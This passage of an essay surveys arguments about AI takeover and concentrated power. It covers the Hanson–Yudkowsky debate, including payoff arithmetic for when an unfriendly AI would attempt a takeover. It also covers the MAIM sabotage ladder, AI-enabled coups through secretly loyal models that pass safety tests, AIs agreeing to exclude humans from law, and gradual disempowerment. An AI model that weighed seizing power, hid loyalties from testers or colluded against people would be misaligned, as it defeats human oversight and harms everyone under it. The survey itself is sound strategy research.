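The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to give one local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The definition leaves open whether the winner takes the option, and what kind of singleton it would create. A superintelligence with nanotechnology that nobody else has and a galactic operating system that the population could control by an 80 per cent vote would both count as singletons.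 Whether the option exists depends on how the technology works, so in Yudkowsky's view talking about it does not create it.

In his answer to Hanson, Yudkowsky divided technologies into those whose progress is smooth, steep or broken by cliffs. He argued that prophecies can be self-fulfilling only when progress is steep, because the result depends on whether people trust each other enough to share only in that case. Where there are cliffs, sharing does not remove the danger. A participant might even leave the sharing agreement, keep watching what the others publish, and build up private advantages. Since Yudkowsky expected AI to have cliffs, he thought the problem existed whatever anyone believed.

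Hanson and Yudkowsky had different self-fulfilling prophecies in mind. Yudkowsky meant one that produces a winner, whereas Hanson meant one that produces a war, which people can fight over a victory that none of them can achieve. In 1914 German generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, but the war lasted more than four years. Expectations also matter if there are cliffs. Yudkowsky mentioned that competitors might make binding agreements before anyone reached a cliff, and enforce them by inspecting source code or by continuous monitoring, but competitors who already think they are at war are unlikely to agree to that.

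His classification does show who bears the burden of proof. Hanson wrote that people can see anything as winner-take-all if they expect others to see it that way, so Yudkowsky needed a separate reason to think AI was special. He needed a very good one if he thought AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. Only the argument about growth could supply that reason, and Hanson did not accept it.

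### What a failed takeover costs

Yudkowsky used a numerical example to try to show that the danger did not depend on anyone's attitude. He imagined an unfriendly AI with a decisive first-mover advantage, such as nanotechnology that nobody else has. Sharing the technology and trading would be worth 10 units of whatever the AI values, and taking over the universe would be worth 1,000. He expected the AI to take over. Hanson answered that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

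In the example, the takeover is certain to work, and neither man worked out what happens if it can fail. Let *p* be the chance of success and *L* the loss from a failed attempt. An attempt is then worth 1,000*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 10 from trading only if *p* is greater than (10 + *L*)/(1,000 + *L*).

| Loss from a failed attempt (*L*) | Chance of success at which takeover starts to pay |
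|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

If the AI loses nothing by failing, it should try to take over even when its chances are poor. If its neighbours can detect a failed attempt and punish it severely, it should usually trade. Yudkowsky imagined an AI so far ahead that *p* was close to 1, so *L* hardly mattered. Hanson imagined many AIs of similar ability, each facing a low *p* and a high *L*. Yudkowsky and Hanson could therefore agree on the values of 10 and 1,000 and still disagree about what the AI would do. Most of their disagreement about war follows from their disagreement about how far ahead one project can get.

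The same arithmetic supports Hanson's point about expectations. *L* is still 1,000, and *q* is the chance that somebody else takes over if this AI (or a government with the same payoffs) holds back. If losing in this way is as bad as a failed attempt, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile falls from 50.5 per cent to 50.5 × (1 − *q*) per cent. That is about 25 per cent if *q* is a half, and about 5 per cent if *q* is 0.9. The technology is the same in every case, so suspicion of rivals alone can make an attempt worthwhile.

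### Whether a computer program can be a declaration of war

In the comments printed beneath "Singletons Rule OK" in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson applied his phrase to the institute's plan, saying that telling the world you are building an AI that will take over sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else. He granted that the team might gather a large coalition, might design the AI not to favour its makers, and might feel that rival projects had left it no choice, but he said the team would still be taking over the world.

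Yudkowsky replied that anybody fighting a total war should at some point stab someone in the throat, and that writing a computer program attacked nobody. He then compared his own position with Hanson's definition of total war. He did think that surrender to "the world" was unacceptable, but he didn't believe the world was committed to total victory over him, he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and he liked both dissent and luxury.

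Yudkowsky was right that the programmers did not meet Hanson's definition of total war, which depended on the attitudes of the people waging it. But Hanson was now concerned with how other people would react. He said he was not very interested in which English words fitted best, and he compared the team to a man stepping on an ant. The man is hardly trying, but an ant that knew what was happening might see it as total war. If the man shows that he intends to squash the ant, and has greatly underestimated what it can do in return, he may get badly hurt. Announcing a takeover could therefore cause serious conflict in a world where no AI could easily carry one out.

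If outsiders in the example would lose 1,000 from a successful takeover and can reliably stop the project at a loss of 10, they should attack as soon as they think its chance of success is above 1 per cent. With an *L* of 1,000, the attempt is not worth making until its chance is above 50.5 per cent. That leaves a wide range in which the project is not worthwhile for its makers but is still worth attacking, and an overconfident team might go ahead with it.

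Hanson made the point most directly in "Wrapping Up" on 7 December, writing that most people who thought Yudkowsky could succeed would surely see announcing such a plan as an act of war, however benevolent he said the AI's values would be. He added that Yudkowsky should push ahead anyway if he was sure. Few people in 2008 thought he could succeed. Hanson observed that if most AI researchers had agreed with Yudkowsky, governments would probably have regulated AI as severely as nuclear weapons. The institute could therefore discuss its plan safely only while most people disbelieved it, but it needed to convince people to get support.

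A fast enough takeoff would leave outsiders no time to react. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect that the AI would never be both visible and weak enough for others to destroy with a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky later wrote that a two-year takeoff would also support his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the public for about three years, though Soviet spies had infiltrated it.

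Yudkowsky also said he had gone to "tremendous lengths" to remove any cause for conflict, by proposing coherent extrapolated volition as a goal that rival projects could share. Hanson answered that such an abstract goal might be a superior kind of love, but it was still the builders' love, and many people would not be grateful to live under it. Yudkowsky compared the builders to someone who values fairness and divides a pie equally, and said such a person is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. He said Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington just a tyrant who wanted democracy.

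This is a good defence against a charge of selfishness but a weaker one against a charge of aggression, because a person who seizes other people's pie to divide it fairly has still seized it. Foreign governments would also have to take the team's word about what it had built. Yudkowsky himself held that no amount of testing could guarantee that an AI had the right values, so outsiders would have very little reason to trust an assurance that it did.

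### How far Hanson agreed

Yudkowsky pressed Hanson to say what he would do if AI turned out to be winner-take-all. Hanson first answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight so that he or those who most shared his values would win. Yudkowsky found this a poor answer because he had wanted a "line of retreat", a plan that makes it bearable to discover one was wrong. He suggested that Hanson might at least call for rules to slow AI down in favour of improving human abilities. Yudkowsky said that if no AI could take off quickly, he himself would turn to human enhancement, or to uploads who set up a central operating system under a constitution and majority vote.

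Hanson then said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, given Yudkowsky's assumptions. In "Stuck In Throat", posted on 30 November, he had already accepted that the institute's advice followed from its predictions. But he found the predictions hard to accept, especially that an AI might double its abilities in an hour while its rivals needed far longer to notice and respond.

Hanson made a larger concession in the comments, where he wrote that it was not obvious that people would *not* want a singleton if they could choose the kind they wanted. He worried about the war that might be needed to create it. Leitl, by contrast, thought absolute control was evil no matter who held it. Hanson's objection is about probabilities and harms, and evidence of a fast local takeoff would have removed most of it.

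### Power without domination

In "Not Taking Over the World", posted on 15 December, Yudkowsky tried to describe a result that nobody could fairly call domination. He asked Hanson to imagine being given unlimited power, which he could use with perfect precision and no side effects, and to say what he would do with it so as *not* to take over the world.

Yudkowsky thought that someone with unlimited power who did not trust himself not to destroy the world was right to do nothing with it, and he agreed that it would be odd to call this a takeover. But doing nothing leaves people sick and poor when the AI's owner could have helped them. Yudkowsky also thought unlimited power removed the usual excuses for ruling harshly. The owner does not need to crush enemies or watch people in case they rebel, so if he does these things, it is because he enjoys being a tyrant. He also cannot say that his AI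 is a new person with interests of its own, because he could have built a device without feelings that just gave people things. If he leaves the decision to others, he is still responsible for the consequences.

A few days earlier, Yudkowsky had guessed that in a good outcome, a superintelligence would set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when nobody needed it any more. He called himself strongly individualistic, and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he didn't think he was allowed to program even this preference into the AI.

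Hanson replied with a story in which a dozen people stand around a ring of power on a pedestal. If they could not make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and decide whom to ask for advice. Yudkowsky complained that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Hanson could only suggest "no sudden moves". He thought it would take a great deal of effort to work out an answer in advance to such an unlikely problem. He approved of Yudkowsky working on it, and objected only that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect other scenarios.

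Hanson's evasion has some merit, because Yudkowsky's question starts after the takeover and the danger of war comes before it. For some time, a real AI would be strong enough to frighten governments but too weak to ignore them. During that time, its makers would have good reasons to monitor and restrain rivals, reasons Yudkowsky had ruled out as excuses for someone with unlimited power. He had described an outcome without domination, but he still needed a way to reach it that other people would not resist.

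### Sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that governments would resist another state's race to build a superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. If the state building the superintelligence loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", and its rivals will then survive only if it lets them. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect and whatever its builders intend.

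Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They described a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies read the project's messages and learn its plans.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the finished model, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
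4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They mainly argued against a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They expected China to spot such a project by satellite and act before it finished. Putting the data centre underground would help little, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

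Their historical examples support less than this. They mention that Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, is a better precedent for the lower steps of the ladder, because states did use it. These cases suggest that governments readily use secret sabotage but often hold back from open attack.

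Hendrycks and colleagues argue from nuclear strategy and cite 52 works, none by Hanson, but they reach a conclusion much like his about how outsiders would react to a bid for supremacy. Their advice is nearly the opposite, because Hanson wanted people to avoid signalling that they were prepared for war, while Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody starts a bid or misreads an attack. In terms of the payoffs above, they hope to lower *p* and raise *L* until a bid no longer makes sense.

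One objection is that they are encouraging the attacks they describe. They deny this, saying that people who analysed nuclear deterrence were not advocating nuclear war. But they go beyond description when they advise states to enlarge their arsenal of cyberattacks and propose measuring success by the number of serious unknown software flaws that could disable a major AI project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak in places. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already begun, whereas MAIM requires a state to act earlier, on its best guess about what a rival's data centre is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site obeys the rules, though they call this idea speculative. They also note that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government that mistakes sabotage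 for a software fault does not learn that its rivals will stop it, so the attack delays the project without deterring the next one.

Most importantly, MAIM works only against projects that rivals can find. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that what an AI can do depends mainly on computing power, so a serious project must be large and visible. Yudkowsky's small team would have relied on insight and could have worked in an ordinary office. If insight is enough, foreign spies may not find such a team in time. MAIM therefore offers a good deal of protection against the huge projects of the 2020s but little against the project the institute had in mind.

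Hendrycks and colleagues called their approach the "Multipolar Strategy" and contrasted it both with calls for a strategic monopoly and with proposals for a single drastic act to stop dangerous AI. They hoped rivals would eventually supervise the slow development of a superintelligence together and share its benefits, rather than remain in a stand-off for decades. This would require the kind of agreement they considered toothless when the proposal was a voluntary pause. They could answer that the threat of sabotage would now give everyone a reason to keep the agreement.

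### Small groups within a state

The stand-off between states leaves open who would control the AI inside each one. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study for the research organization Forethought of how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and described such AI as far beyond the systems of that time.

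Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues identified three ways in which AI could remove this check:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey that person alone.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which does the same to its successors. The army eventually buys robots that pass every safety test and later carry out a coup.
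- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use them to develop weapons or break into military computers.

Davidson and colleagues expected the biggest AI company of 2030 to have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, the coup's leaders might go on to dominate the world.

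Shulman had described the first method in 2008, but as something a well-meaning group might do. In his account, loyal ems that watched one another would overthrow dictators and solve problems that separate states could not. Davidson and colleagues treat that sort of loyalty as a threat. They also point out that people who seize power need not be greedy and may believe that holding back would lead to a global catastrophe, which was the institute's reason for wanting to be first.

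The paper's summary and introduction cite Hendrycks and colleagues on how one country might come to dominate the rest, but do not mention Hanson. The argument is closer to Hibbard's worry about who would control the machines than to Hanson's worry about how outsiders would react. But it strengthens Hanson's remark about benevolent values. If a project's AI had secret loyalties, even most of the people working on it could be wrong about whom it serves, so a sincere promise from them would prove little.

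A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, argued that a human coup would make it much easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take over, though some people might prefer a coup in the hope of preventing that. The commenter reasoned that somebody who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and cannot easily have people keep it under control at the same time. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that the AIs that carried out a coup might then seize power for themselves.

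Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit systems for secret loyalties, secure them even against senior executives, and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. But they admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. Sharing also conflicts to some extent with the aim of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, because each additional group with access gives thieves another place to steal from, even though it makes a coup harder.

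Davidson and colleagues advised governments to protect any single central project against coups, and to avoid having one unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. Yudkowsky could have accepted that condition, because he thought the risk from other people's AIs made one protective project necessary.

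## Would people be safer among many competing AIs?

Hanson thought people could live with one another's AIs if courts, insurers and stock markets kept working. In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", posted on 5 December 2008 during his exchange with Yudkowsky, he offered an institutional remedy for each of two dangers: the project that wins a race may treat the losers badly, and the AIs may rebel against the people who made them.

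### Shares, insurance and standards

His remedy for rivalry came from Imperial, a board game that looks like a First World War game but has bankers as players. A banker whose country is under threat can pay for a war or buy control of the other side. Rival AI projects could likewise buy shares in each other. Suppose two projects compete for a prize of 100. Without shares in each other, the winner's owners get 100 and the loser's get nothing. If each group owns 40 per cent of the other's project, the winners get 60 and the losers 40, so there is much less to gain by skipping safety checks to finish first.

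The shares have value only while the winner has to pay its shareholders. An AI that no court could restrain could refuse to pay, so the shares would help nobody after the kind of takeover Yudkowsky feared. At best, they would make people less eager to race towards such a takeover.

Hanson wanted developers to be liable for AIs that turn on their makers. In "Wrapping Up", he compared them to people who raise pit bulls, who he thought should be allowed to do so only if they can pay for any injuries. Developers would have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for the harm their AIs might plausibly do. Insurers who feared large claims would insist on tests and slow the work down when necessary.

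Liability is a weak deterrent to the largest harms. If a company worth 10 billion dollars runs a 1 per cent risk of doing a trillion dollars of damage, it imposes an expected cost of 10 billion on other people, but bankruptcy limits its own expected loss to 100 million. An insurer probably wouldn't cover the trillion, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Hanson admitted that a project making extremely destructive creatures might get a larger share of the gains than of the losses, and that this could justify wider regulation. In 2023 he proposed a partial fix: courts would award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that showed signs of a runaway AI.

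Yudkowsky immediately said that rebellion was the danger he meant. He did not trust tests to rule it out, so he thought someone had to find the mathematics that would keep an AI's goals intact through a billion changes to itself. Without it, he thought, every well-meaning developer was helpless. Hanson asked why it would not be enough to convince the other developers that the problem was this hard, since they would then wait until someone solved it. He thought the problem was the least cautious project leaders, and suggested that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might produce a shared estimate of the risk that even those leaders would believe.

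Hanson's other safeguard was shared standards, which he had also listed among the things that narrow a leader's lead. New technologies first appear in a confusing variety of designs (he mentioned steam cars and mail sent by pneumatic tube) and then settle on one. But AIs that share a design also share its faults, and competition among many owners gives little protection if all their AIs can fail in the same way on the same day. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers belonging to thousands of unrelated organizations.

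### Why would AIs obey the law?

In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that a law acceptable to both humans and robots matters more than shared values. When robots are vastly more capable than people, he wrote, choosing what kind of robots to live with will be like choosing a country to retire in (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*). Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots used the same law with people as among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a very rich world.

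The robots would need a reason to keep obeying this law once they no longer needed people. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson argued that ems would not exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among the ems. Ems that helped to confiscate one group's property would have to worry that their own group could be next.

Yudkowsky replied that arguing that AIs would not outrun one another was much easier than arguing that they would not outrun people. He thought AIs with no built-in concern for people could easily agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and that all the AIs would gain. He also doubted that selfishness alone could sustain an economy. In some failed states, the police stop buses to collect bribes. He wrote that without any sense of restraint, they would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies.

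Hanson answered that most economists disagreed. Wholly selfish creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing, he argued, but they could still cooperate on a large scale through institutions, and he thought it "far from easy" to organize an extermination while keeping those institutions intact. He also asked why AIs not specially designed to be friendly should be wholly selfish. Two days later he suggested that AIs might reveal their minds to one another to prove their honesty. Yudkowsky thought this made things worse for people, because AIs that could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code would have no trouble agreeing to cut humans out of the legal system.

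Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here. If AIs can check one another's intentions directly, they do not need to judge one another by how they treat humans. A society can also exclude outsiders without undermining the law among its own members. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, and in 1838 the US army drove the Cherokee out. The settlers still trusted their courts to protect their property from one another because the line between them and the Cherokee was clear, and the line between AIs and humans could be just as clear.

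Hanson's best reply is that if newer models keep overtaking older ones, every AI can expect to be slow and unproductive one day, and so has a reason to support a rule that protects the slow. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", he imagined that some ems (emulated human minds) would survive as "ancients" on the margins of far future societies. He did not think anybody would enforce a system that gave the ancients most of the world's income, but he expected people to go on enforcing limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. Even a tiny share of those societies' wealth would be plenty to live on.

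Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. A majority that can cancel the ancients' large claims without wrecking its own law could presumably cancel their small ones too. The small claims might survive because the AIs would give up so little by honouring them. The Earth catches roughly half a billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that wanted energy would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But they would also lose almost nothing if one of them took it, so they might not try hard to prevent that.

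### What competition selects for

Even AIs that start out caring about people may stop if caring puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, described two ways in which competition could produce ever more complex and intelligent forms of life while eliminating everything people value. In one, people hand over more and more of their thinking to outside programs that are not conscious, because buying an answer is cheaper than working it out. The economy keeps growing, but eventually nobody in it experiences anything. In the other, workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because rivals outcompete anyone who spends time on art, jokes or friendship.

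Small differences in growth rate are enough if they last. Suppose 99 per cent of a population spends something on such pleasures and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other 1 per cent spends nothing on them and grows by 10 per cent. After about 500 years the two groups are equal in size, and after about 1,000 years the second makes up 99 per cent of the total.

Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution would favour such beings. Play and friendship, for instance, may make minds more productive. If evolution did favour such beings, he thought people could avoid disaster only by taking control of their own evolution, which would require a singleton. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, added that AIs free to ignore human life and property might outcompete those that had to respect them. Law can prevent this where it makes crime unprofitable,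 but only if the enforcers stay stronger than the criminals.

Hanson agreed with the general principle. Hanson (2003) told the Extropians that, short of unified control over the universe, nobody could take over evolution in the long run. He had already worked out where it might lead. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread between stars by launching "seeds", craft that can grow a new colony wherever they land. The argument runs as follows:

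1. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system many light years away, so it goes to the first seed that lands.
2. Colonists differ in how much they care about speed, and their descendants tend to resemble them.
3. Colonists who spend time or resources on anything else arrive later and find the best places occupied.
4. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier all descend from those who moved fastest.

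Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, *T* the time from one landing to the next, and *G* the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. The frontier advances at *x*/*T*. If *G* is 2, the colonists could leave earlier with fewer seeds and still replace themselves, and any who did would pull ahead of the rest. The winning strategy therefore has the highest *x*/*T* that still keeps *G* at 1. However many seeds a frontier colony launches, on average only one survives to found another colony.

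As an invented example, suppose colonists fly 50 light years at half the speed of light and then spend 100 years at each stop. Each generation takes 200 years, so after 200,000 years they are 50,000 light years out. A rival group that spends one extra year at each stop enjoying itself is by then about 250 light years, or five stops, behind and has no chance of reaching an unclaimed system first. Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

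Yudkowsky cited this paper and its sequel against their author in "Singletons Rule OK". He argued that without central control, agents who could attack one another would spend enormous resources on defence, race to burn the cosmic commons, and degenerate into what the sequel called "hardscrapple" replicators, which do nothing but spread. He found it hard to understand how someone who had described this future could object so strongly to a singleton. He thought any satisfactory future needed some stable rules that held everywhere, though he did not insist on a singleton.

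In the sequel, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He said he was neither praising nor criticizing this world, and that whether it repelled him had to depend on the realistic alternatives. He thought frontier colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, as most people have in hard times.

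The sequel also describes a less bleak future than the one Yudkowsky took from it. Most of the colonized universe eventually lies far behind the frontier, and the 1998 model left that region nearly empty. By 2008, Hanson thought a few colonists who stayed put could refill it. Competition would select only weakly against staying put, so the settlers' aims could be almost anything. They could also keep their territory, because defending a developed system would take far fewer resources than conquering it. A great many societies could therefore have art and leisure, but Yudkowsky's hell polis could exist just as easily, and nobody could invade it.

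Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops. If settlers can cross very long distances at once, selection has few generations to act on, and the settlers may behave quite differently. Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said somebody would have to build a model to find out.

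Even if Hanson's frontier model is correct, it does not show that the first advanced AI must rule the world. Hanson wrote that a strong central government could set the pace of colonization if it acted before the fastest colonists got out of reach. That deadline may come long after the first advanced AI, although the gap might not be very long if the economy doubles every month. The model does show that Hanson's own institutions, courts and insurers, cannot restrain somebody who is moving away too fast for police to catch.

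### Rich owners and poor workers

Copying minds could bring the same pressure to Earth much sooner. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that uploads, which he later called ems, would reproduce quickly and drive down wages. If a computer that can run one em rents for a dollar an hour and the em's work is worth 20 dollars an hour, employers will make more copies until another copy adds only about a dollar's worth of work an hour. Each em then earns barely enough to pay for its hardware, though total output is far greater. Hanson concluded that everyone could be better off if people accepted uploads, or at worst taxed them, instead of trying to delay them.

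In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson expected wages to rise before they fell. In his model, computers at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes human workers more productive at the rest. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described a world of this kind in detail. Billions or trillions of ems, most of them copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, live in dense cities and work most of the time, typically about a thousand times as fast as a human. Many exist for only a few hours to finish one task. In a talk about the book, Hanson said he expected ems to come before other human-level AI because experienced AI researchers had told him that their fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in 20 years, which implied another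 two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than that, so machines that resemble people far less than ems do may well come first.

Hanson did not consider this economy a catastrophe. He expected ems to value their lives even if those lives were hard or short, and in 2008 he wrote that people would authorize copies only when they expected the copies to have lives worth living. An em could also have a beautiful virtual home for almost nothing, so low wages need not mean hunger or squalor. Humans would live on their investments. If the economy doubled every month, 10,000 dollars in a fund that kept pace would become about 41 million in a year. People with no savings would have no such income and would have to compete with ems for work.

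Bryan Caplan accepted much of Hanson's economics, agreeing in a post on Econlib that humans would probably keep living well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running. But in a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he complained that Hanson predicted how ems would behave from how people usually behave, although employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humble workaholics with almost no personal life. That is very close to Bostrom's second scenario. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the resulting worries that these minds would be much like slaves, perhaps bred to like it, and that employers would find it convenient to copy a worker and later switch the copy off. Selection might well produce contented workers, but it could also produce useful workers who are miserable.

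Human wages could also fall further than Hanson's word "subsistence" suggests. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that a technology able to replace people in every task, including tasks not yet invented, could push human pay below what a person needs to survive. An em that needs only a dollar an hour can live on a wage that would starve its human competitor. Hanson's humans therefore need their property far more than today's workers do, and they need to keep it through a period when nobody needs their labor.

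### OpenAI and the argument for many AIs

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Their argument for it drew more on the critics of a singleton than on its defenders. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that humanity restrains the occasional Dr Evil because most people are good, and that many AIs would probably restrain bad actors in the same way. Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so he should not have the power to become a dictator himself.

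The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected within days that sharing the research would help Dr Evil as much as everyone else, and that if AI took off quickly, good people might have no time to respond. Sutskever largely conceded this in a January 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI published eight years later. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, because the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built.

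OpenAI did become less open. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, and it promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building general AI first. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages and set up a for-profit arm. In 2023 it did not disclose the size or design of GPT-4. In August 2025 it released two models that anyone could download, but it kept its strongest models on its own servers.

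Hundreds of millions of people can therefore use OpenAI's models, but the company can alter or withdraw them at any time. This kind of wide distribution is not enough for Altman's argument about Dr Evil, because people who rent their AIs from one company cannot use them to restrain that company. Downloaded models avoid this problem, but Dr Evil can download them too, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

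### Making defence easier

If attack is easier than defence, giving everyone an AI also gives everyone a weapon. In *My Techno-Optimism* (November 2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed changing that balance through "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive or decentralized and "acc" for acceleration. People would speed up technologies that help defenders, such as better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that attackers cannot break into, and would take more care with the rest. He reported that most respondents in all nine of his online polls preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly held by any single group, including an international body.

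Buterin did not think competition would be enough. He worried that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be unstable, partly because he had seen how much effort it took to keep Ethereum decentralized. His proposal is most useful against viruses and hackers, because defenders can block those particular kinds of attack. It is less useful against an AI that persuades people, and almost useless if voters and officials come to rely on AIs for every decision.

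In January 2025 Buterin added two proposals. One was legal liability for people who use, deploy or build AI, which resembles Hanson's proposal. The other was an emergency brake, for use only if liability proved too weak. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the signers could not exempt a friend from a shutdown. Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The brake resembles the chip controls that Hibbard proposed in 2003, and it puts a remarkable amount of power in one place for a decentralist proposal. The signers would still have far less power than a Sysop, because they could not use the brake to make anyone do anything.

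Buterin returned to the subject in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills humanity with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objected that the AI in the story invented astonishing technology while everyone else's defences barely improved. If AI can cure most diseases by then, he argued, it can also help people detect and stop new ones. He thought this weakened the case for helping one well-meaning power build superintelligent AI first, and strengthened the case for spreading defensive technology as widely as possible. Whether the defences can spread in time depends on how far ahead the leading AI is, and on whether people install physical protections such as air filters.

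### Losing control without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that a world could defend itself against every hostile AI and still stop serving people. They thought that firms, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them. As AIs take over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in others. Companies that run on AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and governments funded by taxes from those companies have less reason to listen to voters.

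This can happen even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks. Each owner may have a good reason to use AI, since a firm that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore thought that making individual AIs obedient was not enough, and they knew of no concrete plan that would be sufficient.

Their closest historical comparison is with states funded by oil, whose rulers often neglect citizens they don't need to tax. Norway is a partial counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Good institutions can therefore survive when a government no longer depends on taxing its citizens. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its army, hospitals and oil rigs, and an economy run by AIs might not need people for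 anything.

The argument is awkward for Hanson because the comfortable retirees in "Prefer Law to Values" have already lost their influence. They own property in a country where they do no work and command no soldiers, and they depend on the goodwill or habits of those who do. He could reply that most retired people already live this way, but today's retirees can vote and have children among the people who run things.

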